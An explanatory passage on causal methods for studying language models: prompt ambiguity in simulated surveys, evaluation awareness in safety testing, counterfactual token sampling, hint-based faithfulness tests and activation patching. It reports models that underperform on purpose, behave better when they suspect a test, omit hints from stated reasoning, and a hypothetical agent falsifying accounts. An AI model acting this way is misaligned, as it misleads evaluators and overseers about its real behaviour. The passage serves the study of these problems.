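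Gui and Toubia use Pearl's notation to explain the problem. A prompt that gives a price and asks for a decision could be a question about $P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{price}))$, what shoppers do when someone sets the price, or about $P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price})$, what they do when the price happens to be at that level. A model that has learned mostly from records of ordinary life may well answer the second question. Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. No model, however capable, can answer both correctly, because it receives the same text both times.

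They describe the result as confounding. That is right for the shops the model imitates, where the type of shop influences both prices and purchases. The experiment on the model is unconfounded in the strict sense, because the price the researchers chose caused the model to assume a particular price for the rival. They therefore correctly measured how the price line affected the model's answer, but not how price affects shoppers.

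### Stating more facts

An economist working with sales data would adjust for the rival's price and the type of customer. A researcher can do the equivalent in a prompt by stating both. Gui and Toubia described 500 invented customers for each product by age, income and similar facts. This improved the demand curve, but it still didn't match the human one. For Coca-Cola, they then also fixed the rival's price at $8.26. The simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it.

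Real shoppers vary more, because many don't check the other price. Mentioning that price in the prompt gave it more weight than it has in a shop, an effect psychologists call focalism. Adjusting for a variable in sales data doesn't have this drawback, because the customers made their decisions before the economist chose the variable.

Gui and Toubia also measured how the error changed as they added facts about real survey respondents. With 14 demographic facts, the predicted chance of a purchase was off by 0.225 on average. Adding a fifteenth fact, a score for how readily the person spends money, reduced the error to 0.097. The error then rose as they added measures such as risk aversion and numeracy, reaching 0.203 with 25 facts. They suggest focalism as the reason for this rise. But they added the facts in only one order, so the rise may have come from particular facts rather than from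 their number.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Researchers usually blind human subjects to the design of an experiment, because people who guess its purpose may change their behaviour to suit it. For simulations, Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model the design. Their blinded prompt told the model that it was a customer and gave it one price. The unblinded prompt told it that it was an expert in predicting customer behaviour, that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the random draw. A price drawn at random carries no information about the rival's price, so it gives the model no basis for inferring one.

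Unblinding reduced the error in every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In one version, they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases to the training data, which were misleading because they included only decisions to buy. The table gives the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase when training and testing used the same type of prompt.

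| Extra training for GPT-4o mini | Blinded prompts | Unblinded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey answers | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Survey answers and Amazon purchases | 0.233 | 0.120 |

Without extra training, the unblinded model was still off by about 40 percentage points, so unblinding alone didn't make it a usable substitute for a survey. Fine-tuning on human answers helped far more. Unblinding was most useful with the mixed data, where it prevented almost all of the damage from the Amazon records.

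Besides disclosing that the price was random, the unblinded prompt changes the model's role from customer to forecaster and reveals the range of prices, which gives a clue to the regular price. Because this is a compound treatment, the improvement can't be attributed to the disclosure. A prompt that included the new role and the price range but left out the randomisation would help to separate these effects.

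Lin also objects that describing the experiment may change the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate. A prompt that specifies the task too strongly may measure how well the model follows instructions instead of how it is disposed to behave. A human survey can show whether unblinding improved predictions about shoppers, but there may be no such benchmark for how the model itself behaves. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI agent would falsify a company's accounts can't tell it that the company is invented, because the agent might behave well for that reason alone. But the agent may also figure out that the company is invented without being told.

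### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. It has become common enough to interfere with safety testing. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated this awareness in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, calls the rates significant for Claude Mythos 5, as they had been for Opus 4.8. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model stated its awareness so often that the results would have been unreliable.

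Suppose that an agent falsifies the accounts in 10% of cases when it believes the company is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If $s$ is the share of cases in which it suspects a test, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$0.01\,s + 0.10\,(1 - s)$$

A researcher wants to know whether the agent behaves worse when more money is at stake, so she changes a sum in the scenario from five thousand dollars to five million. The larger sum looks contrived, so the agent suspects a test in 60% of cases instead of 20%, and misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 4.6%. She may conclude that high stakes make the agent more careful, although the sum affected its behaviour only by raising suspicion. If the agent suspected a test in only 2% of real cases, whatever the sum, it would falsify about 9.8% of real accounts.

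The agent's suspicion that it is being tested is a mediator here, because the edit raises suspicion and suspicion lowers misbehaviour. It isn't a confounder, because the researcher chose the edit before the agent saw the prompt, so suspicion couldn't have influenced that choice. It could become one if she rewrote only the scenarios that the agent had called tests and compared them with the ones she left alone.

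Randomising the edit does not remove the effect that passes through the model's suspicion, because the fall of 3.6 points is a real effect of the edit during the test. Comparing it with a baseline edit, such as a matched paraphrase, removes this effect only if the baseline raises suspicion by the same amount. To predict how the sum would affect the model's behaviour in a real company, the researcher needs to estimate its effect with suspicion held at the level found there.

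She might try to hold suspicion fixed by discarding every transcript in which the agent mentions a test. In the example, this works if the agent always states its suspicions, because it then misbehaves in 10% of the remaining cases with either sum. If it states only half of them, it misbehaves in 9.0% of the remaining cases with the smaller sum and 6.1% with the larger, so most of the spurious effect remains. She must also assume that the discarded cases were otherwise like the ones she kept.

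The same arithmetic applies to two versions of a model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. On two sets of harmful requests, stated awareness of being evaluated was similar after the first two stages and substantially higher after the last, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who saw safer answers after that stage would have to check whether the model had become safer or only more likely to classify requests as tests.

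### Realistic and artificial scenarios

One way to measure the effect of awareness is to compare the model's behaviour in realistic and artificial versions of the same scenario. This requires no access to the model's internals. But the realistic version usually has other differences, such as longer documents or more detailed characters, which may affect behaviour directly. If the model misbehaves 8.2% of the time in the realistic version and 4.6% in the artificial one, awareness could account for all, some or none of the difference.

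Making a scenario more realistic may not reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave and found that evaluation awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. A researcher who adds convincing emails to an implausible task may therefore see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that awareness doesn't matter.

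A shorter edit tells the model directly who it is talking to. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of such prompts, with openings like "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested. Such a pair would be a flawed test of behaviour, because the model may not believe the sentence. The edit also changes who could be harmed, since a harmful answer to an AI evaluator hurts nobody.

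Even a clean comparison wouldn't reveal why the model's behaviour depends on signs of a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fragility, where the model has overfitted to the style of test prompts, from strategic dependence, where it uses those signs to pursue different objectives in different settings. Behaviour within the evaluation isn't enough to tell the two apart.

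### Editing the stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can delete or replace a remark in that reasoning, such as "this appears to be a test", let the model continue, and compare the answers. This avoids the main weakness of comparing two versions of a scenario, because the scenario stays the same.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used this method on models that deliberately did badly in tests. In 2,402 of 2,419 samples (99.3%), the reasoning mentioned the plan to underperform, and replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer. If replacing it had made no difference, the mention of the plan would have been only a by-product.

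This is strong evidence that the written reasoning mattered, but weaker evidence that awareness of being tested did. The keywords for such reasoning included "incorrect answer" and "underperform" as well as "being evaluated", so the replacement removed the plan to fail along with the recognition of the test. Isolating the effect of awareness would require removing only the remark about being tested.

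The wording of the remark matters too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that stated awareness isn't a single quantity that evaluators can simply suppress. It reports that, on a dataset called FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. These figures are associations, since the request itself may influence both the remark and the answer. Still, they suggest that inserting "this is a test" into the reasoning could raise or lower compliance, depending on what the model infers the test is for.

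Editing also can't remove awareness that the model never states. To measure this unstated awareness, researchers train a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when it seems to be in a test. Extra type hints on test-like prompts then reveal awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, repeatedly resampled one such model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. A 7.0% gap in type-hint use between test and deployment prompts remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%.

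*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* found less hidden awareness in models of this kind. By default, the models stated nearly all of their awareness, but they left a significant amount unstated when instructed to answer immediately, without reasoning. The amount of hidden awareness therefore varies with the model and the instructions. Because these models acquired their habit through special training, the figures can't be assumed to hold for a commercial model that is cautious in tests for other reasons.

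### Steering internal representations

A researcher with access to a model's activations can try to directly change its awareness of being tested. In a method called steering, she finds a direction that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones, then adds it to or subtracts it from the activations while the model runs and checks whether behaviour changes.

Such directions exist, but they correspond only loosely to what models write. In all six open models that Heidari and colleagues examined, a direction separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance. But a prompt's score along that direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. In the models the researchers steered, pushing the activations towards the test side still raised the average rating of stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the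 other way had no consistent effect, because the rating was already close to zero.

The result can also depend on how strongly the model is steered. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering a single layer had marginal effects in three models. Steering three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points and affected two other tasks, while steering in random directions reproduced none of these effects. A null result from weak steering is therefore poor evidence that evaluation awareness makes no difference.

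A random direction is a weak control, however, because it probably has no meaning to the model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used a stronger control when it steered a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI with features related to scheming and, separately, with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both raised evaluation awareness similarly. An experimenter who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming has a special link to evaluation awareness.

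Steering can also change behaviour by means other than the model's awareness of being tested. If the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with the one for "refuse this request", subtracting the first will weaken refusals even if the model's beliefs about the test don't affect them. Feng and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect arises this way in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activations differed between sentences mentioning a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, and fixed each one at its average value outside those sentences. Fixing 5,000 of them almost eliminated stated awareness. Fixing larger sets also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

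They first checked whether the missing remarks explained the fall in refusals. On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing 30,000 randomly chosen neurons reduced them only to 54.5%. Most of the fall on these questions must therefore have come through something other than the text.

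Then they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that lay along the refusal direction. If $\rho_A$ is the refusal rate without intervention, $\rho_B$ the rate with the plain intervention, and $\rho_C$ the rate with the refusal part preserved, the total change splits into two:

$$\rho_B - \rho_A = (\rho_C - \rho_A) + (\rho_B - \rho_C)$$

The second term, the effect of disturbing the refusal direction, accounted for 48 to 57% of the fall, depending on how many neurons they fixed. They split the first term by whether the model had originally mentioned a test. Cases where it mentioned one accounted for 4 to 10% of the fall, though given the uncertainty this share could be zero. The other 39 to 47% came from cases with no mention of a test, so this part reflects unstated awareness or other internal changes.

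The split shows where the effect travels inside the network, but not whether awareness caused it. If these neurons respond because the model has recognised a test, their push towards refusal may be how awareness produces refusals. The split therefore doesn't show that about half of the effect has nothing to do with awareness.

Anthropic faced a similar ambiguity with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Other evaluations showed limited effects. Anthropic takes these results as some evidence that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests.

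In the accounting example, steering that lowered suspicion only from 60% to 30% would raise misbehaviour from 4.6% to 7.3%, still well below the 10% rate when the agent believes the company is real. A steered test therefore underestimates misbehaviour in deployment if some awareness remains, and may overestimate it if the steering also weakens refusals directly. Both errors can occur in the same experiment, so the rate measured under steering isn't a reliable upper or lower bound.

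Anthropic also suggests that the model's check for whether it is being tested may just be part of how it recognises misuse. The model would then run the same check with real users, and a test that suppressed it would make the model look worse than it is. As thezvi remarks, this shouldn't be hard to verify. If the explanation is right, the same representations should be active when real users attempt misuse, and inhibiting them on records of those attempts should make the model more likely to cooperate with the misuse.

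## Explaining one particular answer

Suppose that a model reads a patient's file and recommends A, rest at home, B, a clinic visit, or C, the emergency department. It recommends rest, and the patient turns out to have had a heart attack. Her family asks whether the model would have sent a man with the same symptoms to the emergency department. A researcher runs the model many times on her file and on a copy that describes a man, and finds these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

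| | A (rest) | B (clinic) | C (emergency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual file | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| File describing a man | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The edit makes the model much less likely to recommend rest. This interventional result holds for this patient's file, not only on average over many patients. But the family asked a counterfactual question about a single run. The model recommends rest for the man a fifth of the time, so it might have recommended rest in that run even with the edit.

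### Holding the random draw fixed

Most models draw each token at random, so the researcher can't settle the question by submitting the edited file once. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) explains that she would have to change the text and also make the sampler, the component that draws the tokens, behave exactly as it did in the original run. Reusing the random seed isn't enough, because the edited text may contain a different number of tokens. She needs a rule for how a random draw becomes a token, which the probabilities alone don't determine.

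One common sampler draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides that interval into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. If the order is A, B, C, the model answers A for the actual file when $u$ is below 0.5. For the man's file, it answers A when $u$ is below 0.2, B when $u$ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and C when $u$ is higher. Since the model recommended A, $u$ must have been below 0.5. With the same $u$, the model would have recommended rest (A) for the man with probability $0.2/0.5 = 0.40$ and a clinic visit (B) with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.60$, and it would not have sent him to the emergency department (C).

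If the programmer had listed the tokens in the order A, C, B, the answer would have been quite different. The man would have gone to the emergency department with probability 0.60 and never to the clinic.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, showed this dependence on order while studying whether a different treatment policy would have saved particular patients. In their example, an intervention leaves the probability of the observed outcome at 0.25 and lowers the probability of another outcome from 0.30 to 0.25. With one ordering, the counterfactual switches to the outcome that the intervention made less likely.

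The outputs do put some limits on the answer. The model recommends rest in 20% of runs on the man's file, so at most $0.2/0.5 = 40\%$ of the draws that produce A for the actual patient could also produce rest on the man's file. The recommendation would therefore have been different with a probability of at least 60%, whatever the sampler. But the probability that it would have been the emergency department could be anything from 0 to 1.

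### The Gumbel-max sampler

Oberst and Sontag proposed a sampler that doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. It gives each token $k$ a score and picks the highest:

$$T = \arg\max_k\,(\log p_k + G_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the token's probability and the $G_k$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, $P(G \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. This distribution comes from extreme value theory, where it describes the largest of many values. With this choice of noise, token $k$ wins with probability exactly $p_k$.

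In the patient's case, replacing the file changes A's score by $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$, does not change B's score, and raises C's score by 0.92. Suppose the original scores were 0.60 for A, −0.40 for B and −0.90 for C. With the same noise, the scores with the man's file are −0.32, −0.40 and 0.02, so C wins. If A's original score had been 1.50, it would have dropped only to 0.58, and A would still have won.

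Usually nobody has recorded the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe how to draw noise that fits a text the model has already produced. At each position, they first draw a score for the observed token from the distribution of the winning score. They then draw a score for every other token, conditional on it being lower. Subtracting each token's log-probability from its score leaves the noise, which they reuse in the changed run. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over what the model would have produced.

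| Sampler | A (rest) | B (clinic) | C (emergency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, order A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Interval, order A, C, B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

All three samplers produce A, B and C at the same rates on either file, so no amount of output data can show which row is right. The family's answer depends on a software detail that does not affect the model's observable behaviour.

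Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a different token can replace the observed one only if the change multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the observed token's. This rules out the strange switch in their example, but it doesn't help the family. The edit multiplied the probability of A by 0.4, B by 1 and C by 2.5, so the condition allows either B or C to replace A, and all three rows satisfy it.

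Ravfogel and colleagues also argue for Gumbel-max from a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. A sampler in Thurstone's family adds independent noise from one distribution to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. When there are more than two tokens, Gumbel-max, which uses Gumbel noise, is the only such sampler that reproduces the model's probabilities, but this isn't evidence that a given chatbot uses a sampler from that family. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by citing precedent and simplicity, and acknowledge that other samplers are also stable.

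### Counterfactual text

The same method works for longer texts, one token at a time. Chatzi and colleagues had a Llama 3 model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random draws, the new story diverged from the original after a few tokens. When they reused the original draws, the next sentence stayed the same, but Maeve was later reunited with her lost love. Once one token differs, the model computes all later probabilities from a different text, so the stories diverge before long even with the same draws.

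The researchers also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 user questions. The rest of the answer stayed closer to the original with shared Gumbel noise than with fresh draws. An interval sampler with shared noise fell in between, so the choice of sampler also affects the results on real text.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT-2 XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome, and asked how 75 sentences that put it in Paris would have read if the edited model had generated them. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome as the location. The edit was another compound treatment, because it changed more than the museum's location. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Continuations of random Wikipedia sentences also changed by 10 to 15%, measured by edit distance.

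Chatzi and colleagues also used shared noise to look for bias. They had the Llama model invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. When they switched a person's sex and regenerated what followed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the medians alone would not have shown this. With enough runs, fresh noise would have revealed the same average effect, because an average difference doesn't depend on whether the two runs share noise. Sharing it mainly reduces the number of runs needed. However, the claim that a particular woman would have earned more as a man does depend on the sampler.

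### Beckers's objection

Beckers (2026) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the Gumbel method rests on an ambiguous reading of what a language model is. Taken literally, a model is a program on a deterministic machine, and its random numbers come from a generator whose state may depend on something like the time of day. The family's question then has a definite answer, but that answer might have been different if the model had run on another day. On the idealised reading, which Beckers takes to be the intended one, a model is a set of probability distributions and each draw is truly random, so there is no hidden noise to hold fixed.

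The Gumbel method fits neither reading. It replaces the actual sampler with a more convenient one, which changes the model under the literal reading. It also assumes that the prompt and the noise fully determine the output, which is false under the idealised reading.

Beckers's alternative is to run the model again on the changed prompt. If $x$ and $y$ are the actual prompt and output, and $x^*$ is a different prompt, the probability that the output would have been $y^*$ is

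$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

For the man's file, this gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the same as if nobody had seen the original recommendation. Beckers derives the rule from a theory of causal models with irreducible chance, in which an observed run gives information only about what its own inputs produced. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, the original run gives no information about the new answer. The rule works for any commercial model because it requires no access to the sampler.

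A researcher can impose counterfactual stability by excluding the tokens it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Beckers shows that Gumbel-max can also change the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens. In one of his examples, the observed answer becomes impossible under the changed prompt, and the other two answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. Gumbel-max changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although neither stability nor the observed answer justifies the shift.

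Under the simple rule, finding that the answer would probably have been different doesn't show that the edit mattered. Beckers considers a model that picks one of 1,000 values with equal probability, whatever the prompt. Under his rule, a different prompt would have produced a different value 99.9% of the time, even though the prompt has no influence. To find out whether an edit mattered, the researcher again needs the noise floor from runs of the original. In the patient's case, a new run on the man's file gives something other than rest 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a new run on her own file.

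Beckers presents his theory as a general one that can include stability when a task calls for it. He mentions later work that used shared noise to compare models with fewer samples, and his objection doesn't apply to that use. Chatzi and colleagues' implementation stores the state of the random number generator for every token. If a service really ran this way, the Gumbel counterfactual would be a checkable fact about that service. Without such a record, the family can learn that the recommendation would probably have been different for a man, but not whether it would have been the emergency department.

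### Planting a hint to check the stated reasons

A user may take a model's written reasoning as the explanation of its answer. Researchers test this explanation by introducing a known cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they count the answer as influenced and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint is often called the faithfulness rate.

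Turpin and colleagues used edited prompts to test models' stated reasoning in 2023. Chen and colleagues extended the approach to reasoning models in 2025 and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the answers that a hint in the prompt had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported 74.8% for the same model. It suggests three reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and its judge, a Claude Sonnet model, accepted a broader range of remarks as acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so a ranking of models means little unless the hints and the judge are the same. Both studies still found many influenced answers that did not acknowledge the hint, about one in four in the newer study.

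Calling an answer "influenced" is itself a counterfactual claim about a single run. Suppose that a model picks C 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. By the same reasoning as for the patient, the hint made the difference in at least

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.10}{0.50} = 80\%$$

of the runs in which the model saw the hint and picked C. The figure is exactly 80% under what Oberst and Sontag call monotonicity, which here means that the hint never turns the model away from C. The other 20% would have been C anyway. A model that mentioned the hint exactly when it mattered would then score 80% instead of 100%. Discarding questions on which an earlier run without the hint produced C doesn't solve this, because that run used a different random draw.

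Repeated sampling can help with this problem. If the model picks C in 1% of runs without the hint and 95% with it, the hint made the difference in at least 98.9% of its C answers with the hint, regardless of the sampler. A researcher who keeps only such questions can classify single answers with confidence, but her result applies only to hints with a strong effect.

A hint test also needs a baseline edit, but hints have an advantage over changes to a patient's sex because each hint points to a particular answer. If the researcher varies which option the hint names and the model's answers change to match, general sensitivity to wording is an unlikely explanation.

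A high rate of acknowledgement can be misleading too. A model that mentions every hint would score 100%, even if it couldn't tell which ones had affected it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) still found, after accounting for false positives, that reasoning models described the cues in their prompts significantly better than other models did. It suggests that training with rule-based rewards may be responsible, but this is a hypothesis because developers haven't published training details for every model.

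### What an unmentioned hint shows

If a hint strongly affects the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is an incomplete account of what influenced the answer. A user who relied on the reasoning to detect such influences would miss the hint's effect.

The stated reasons may still have played a part. The hint may have led the model to focus more on option C and write a good argument for it, and that argument may then have produced the answer. In that case, the written argument would be a mediator, and so a cause of the answer. The researcher can test for this by replacing the argument and keeping the hint.

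A model's failure to mention a hint isn't evidence of deliberate concealment either. The model may not represent the hint as a reason, just as a person who picks the first item on a menu may not know that its position mattered. To show concealment, researchers would need evidence that the model represents the hint's influence and leaves it out. Comparing prompts and answers isn't enough to show this.

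The result is also hard to extend to other kinds of reasoning. A model can easily use a hint that names the answer without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without written steps. It could therefore hide its use of a hint and still have to reveal its calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that written reasoning may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful" in this sense (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

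## Measuring the effect of a part of the model

A model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer, but a researcher with access to the model's internals can examine the computation itself. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

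### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. A researcher might run a model on a thousand harmful and harmless requests, record the activations of one part, and find that a probe classifies 99% of the requests correctly. That part carries information about harmfulness, but the model may not use that information when it refuses a request.

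Suppose she swaps the part's activations between the harmful and harmless runs, and the refusal rates stay the same. Then the part has no effect on refusal, however accurate the probe was. The probe detected only an association, which arose because the prompt influences both the part's activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues mention a case in which a probe was accurate but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

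A model's activations contain a lot of information that the model may not use for a particular answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on this prompt reflect that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. A probe might well recover all three. To find out which parts of the model the answer "Rome" depends on, the researcher has to change the activations of different parts of the model.

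### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $a$ be a harmful prompt and $a'$ a harmless one, and let $M(a)$ be the activation of some part when the model reads $a$. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the probability that the model refuses when it reads the harmful prompt but this part has the activation it would have on the harmless one. The total effect of the change of prompt is

$$\text{TE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

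The part is a mediator between the prompt and refusal. The indirect effect is the change in refusal when the researcher keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the part's activation. The direct effect is the change in refusal when she switches the prompt and keeps the part's activation fixed, so it includes every route that bypasses the part. Such routes always exist because the residual stream carries information around each part.

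In medicine, nobody can observe $Y(a, M(a'))$. If a drug works partly by raising the level of a protein, a doctor who gives a patient the drug can't know what the patient's protein level would have been without it. Statisticians therefore need further assumptions to estimate direct and indirect effects. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) singles out the assumption that the treatment doesn't affect any variable that confounds the mediator and the outcome. With a language model, a researcher can record $M(a')$ in one run and insert it in another, and so measure $Y(a, M(a'))$ directly.

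Jesse Vig and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. Researchers replace part of a model's internal state in one run with the state from another run, then measure how the output changes. They now usually call this procedure activation patching.

### How to patch an activation

The researcher starts by choosing two prompts, and their differences limit what she can find. If she takes activations from "The Louvre is in" and inserts them in the run on "The Colosseum is in", she can locate the parts that deal with the landmark. If she takes them from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, she can locate the parts that deal with the language. She can't find parts that respond to both prompts in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country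 Joe Biden leads. This would reveal parts that distinguish the politicians, but not parts that make the answer a country. They recommend prompts with narrow differences for exploring a model and a wider range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

Next she chooses a part, which can be as large as the residual stream at one layer or as small as a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large parts, whose effects are easier to detect but less informative. For example, if she replaces the whole residual stream at some layer, for every token, with its state on the other prompt, the model computes from that layer on exactly what it would have computed on the other prompt. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, whichever layer she picks. With small parts, she can also test whether one part directly influences another by using path patching, in which the new activation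 reaches only one later part.

The replacement value can be the part's value from the run on the other prompt, an average over many prompts, or zero. Researchers call it ablation when they replace the value with an average or zero. The value from the other run isolates the difference between the two prompts, while an average removes everything about the part that varies from prompt to prompt, including information unrelated to refusal. Zero requires no second prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zeroing takes a model outside its normal range by construction. If refusals fall after the researcher zeroes a part, the part may contribute to refusal, or zeroing it may have damaged the model more generally.

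In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the results depend on the second run. They took prompts about facts, such as the location of a landmark, and either swapped in another landmark or added random noise to the model's representation of the original one. They then restored the MLP outputs from the intact run, five layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as large with noise as with a swapped landmark.

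Zhang and Nanda also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, including 13 in the main groups. When they measured the probability of the correct name, each method detected 6 of the 13, but not the same 6. Noise also made a head known to help with the task appear to hurt it. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that ordinary text doesn't produce, and they recommend swapping words instead.

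The researcher also has to choose an output measure. Probabilities are easy to interpret, but how much they change depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because the parts of a transformer add their outputs together, so their contributions to this difference are roughly additive. When Zhang and Nanda switched from probabilities to logit differences, while still swapping words in the prompt, they detected both of the heads that make the correct name less likely, rather than just one.

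The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that damages the model and makes all tokens about equally likely will make the wrong answer less likely, which looks like an improvement. The researcher should therefore check each answer separately. To measure refusal, she may have to sample whole answers and count the refusals, because a model can refuse in many words.

Finally, she runs the experiment in both directions. In noising, she runs the model on the prompt that produces the behaviour and inserts an activation from the other prompt to see whether the behaviour breaks down. In denoising, she runs the model on the other prompt and inserts an activation from the prompt that produces the behaviour to see whether it appears.

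Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The other prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron prevents the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who used only denoising would overlook the head. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the behaviour.

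### Why the two directions disagree

Suppose that a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. The researcher patches one part in both directions and gets these refusal probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Part's activation from the harmful prompt | Part's activation from the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the harmful prompt | 0.9 | 0.5 |
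| Model reads the harmless prompt | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Noising (first row) gives an indirect effect of $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, and denoising (second row) gives $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Both are correct, but noising measures the part's effect when the rest of the model is responding to a harmful prompt, and denoising measures it when the rest is responding to a harmless one. The part has a larger effect in the first case, perhaps because a later part triggers a refusal only if it receives signals from both this part and another.

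The gap between the two effects is the interaction between the part and the routes around it:

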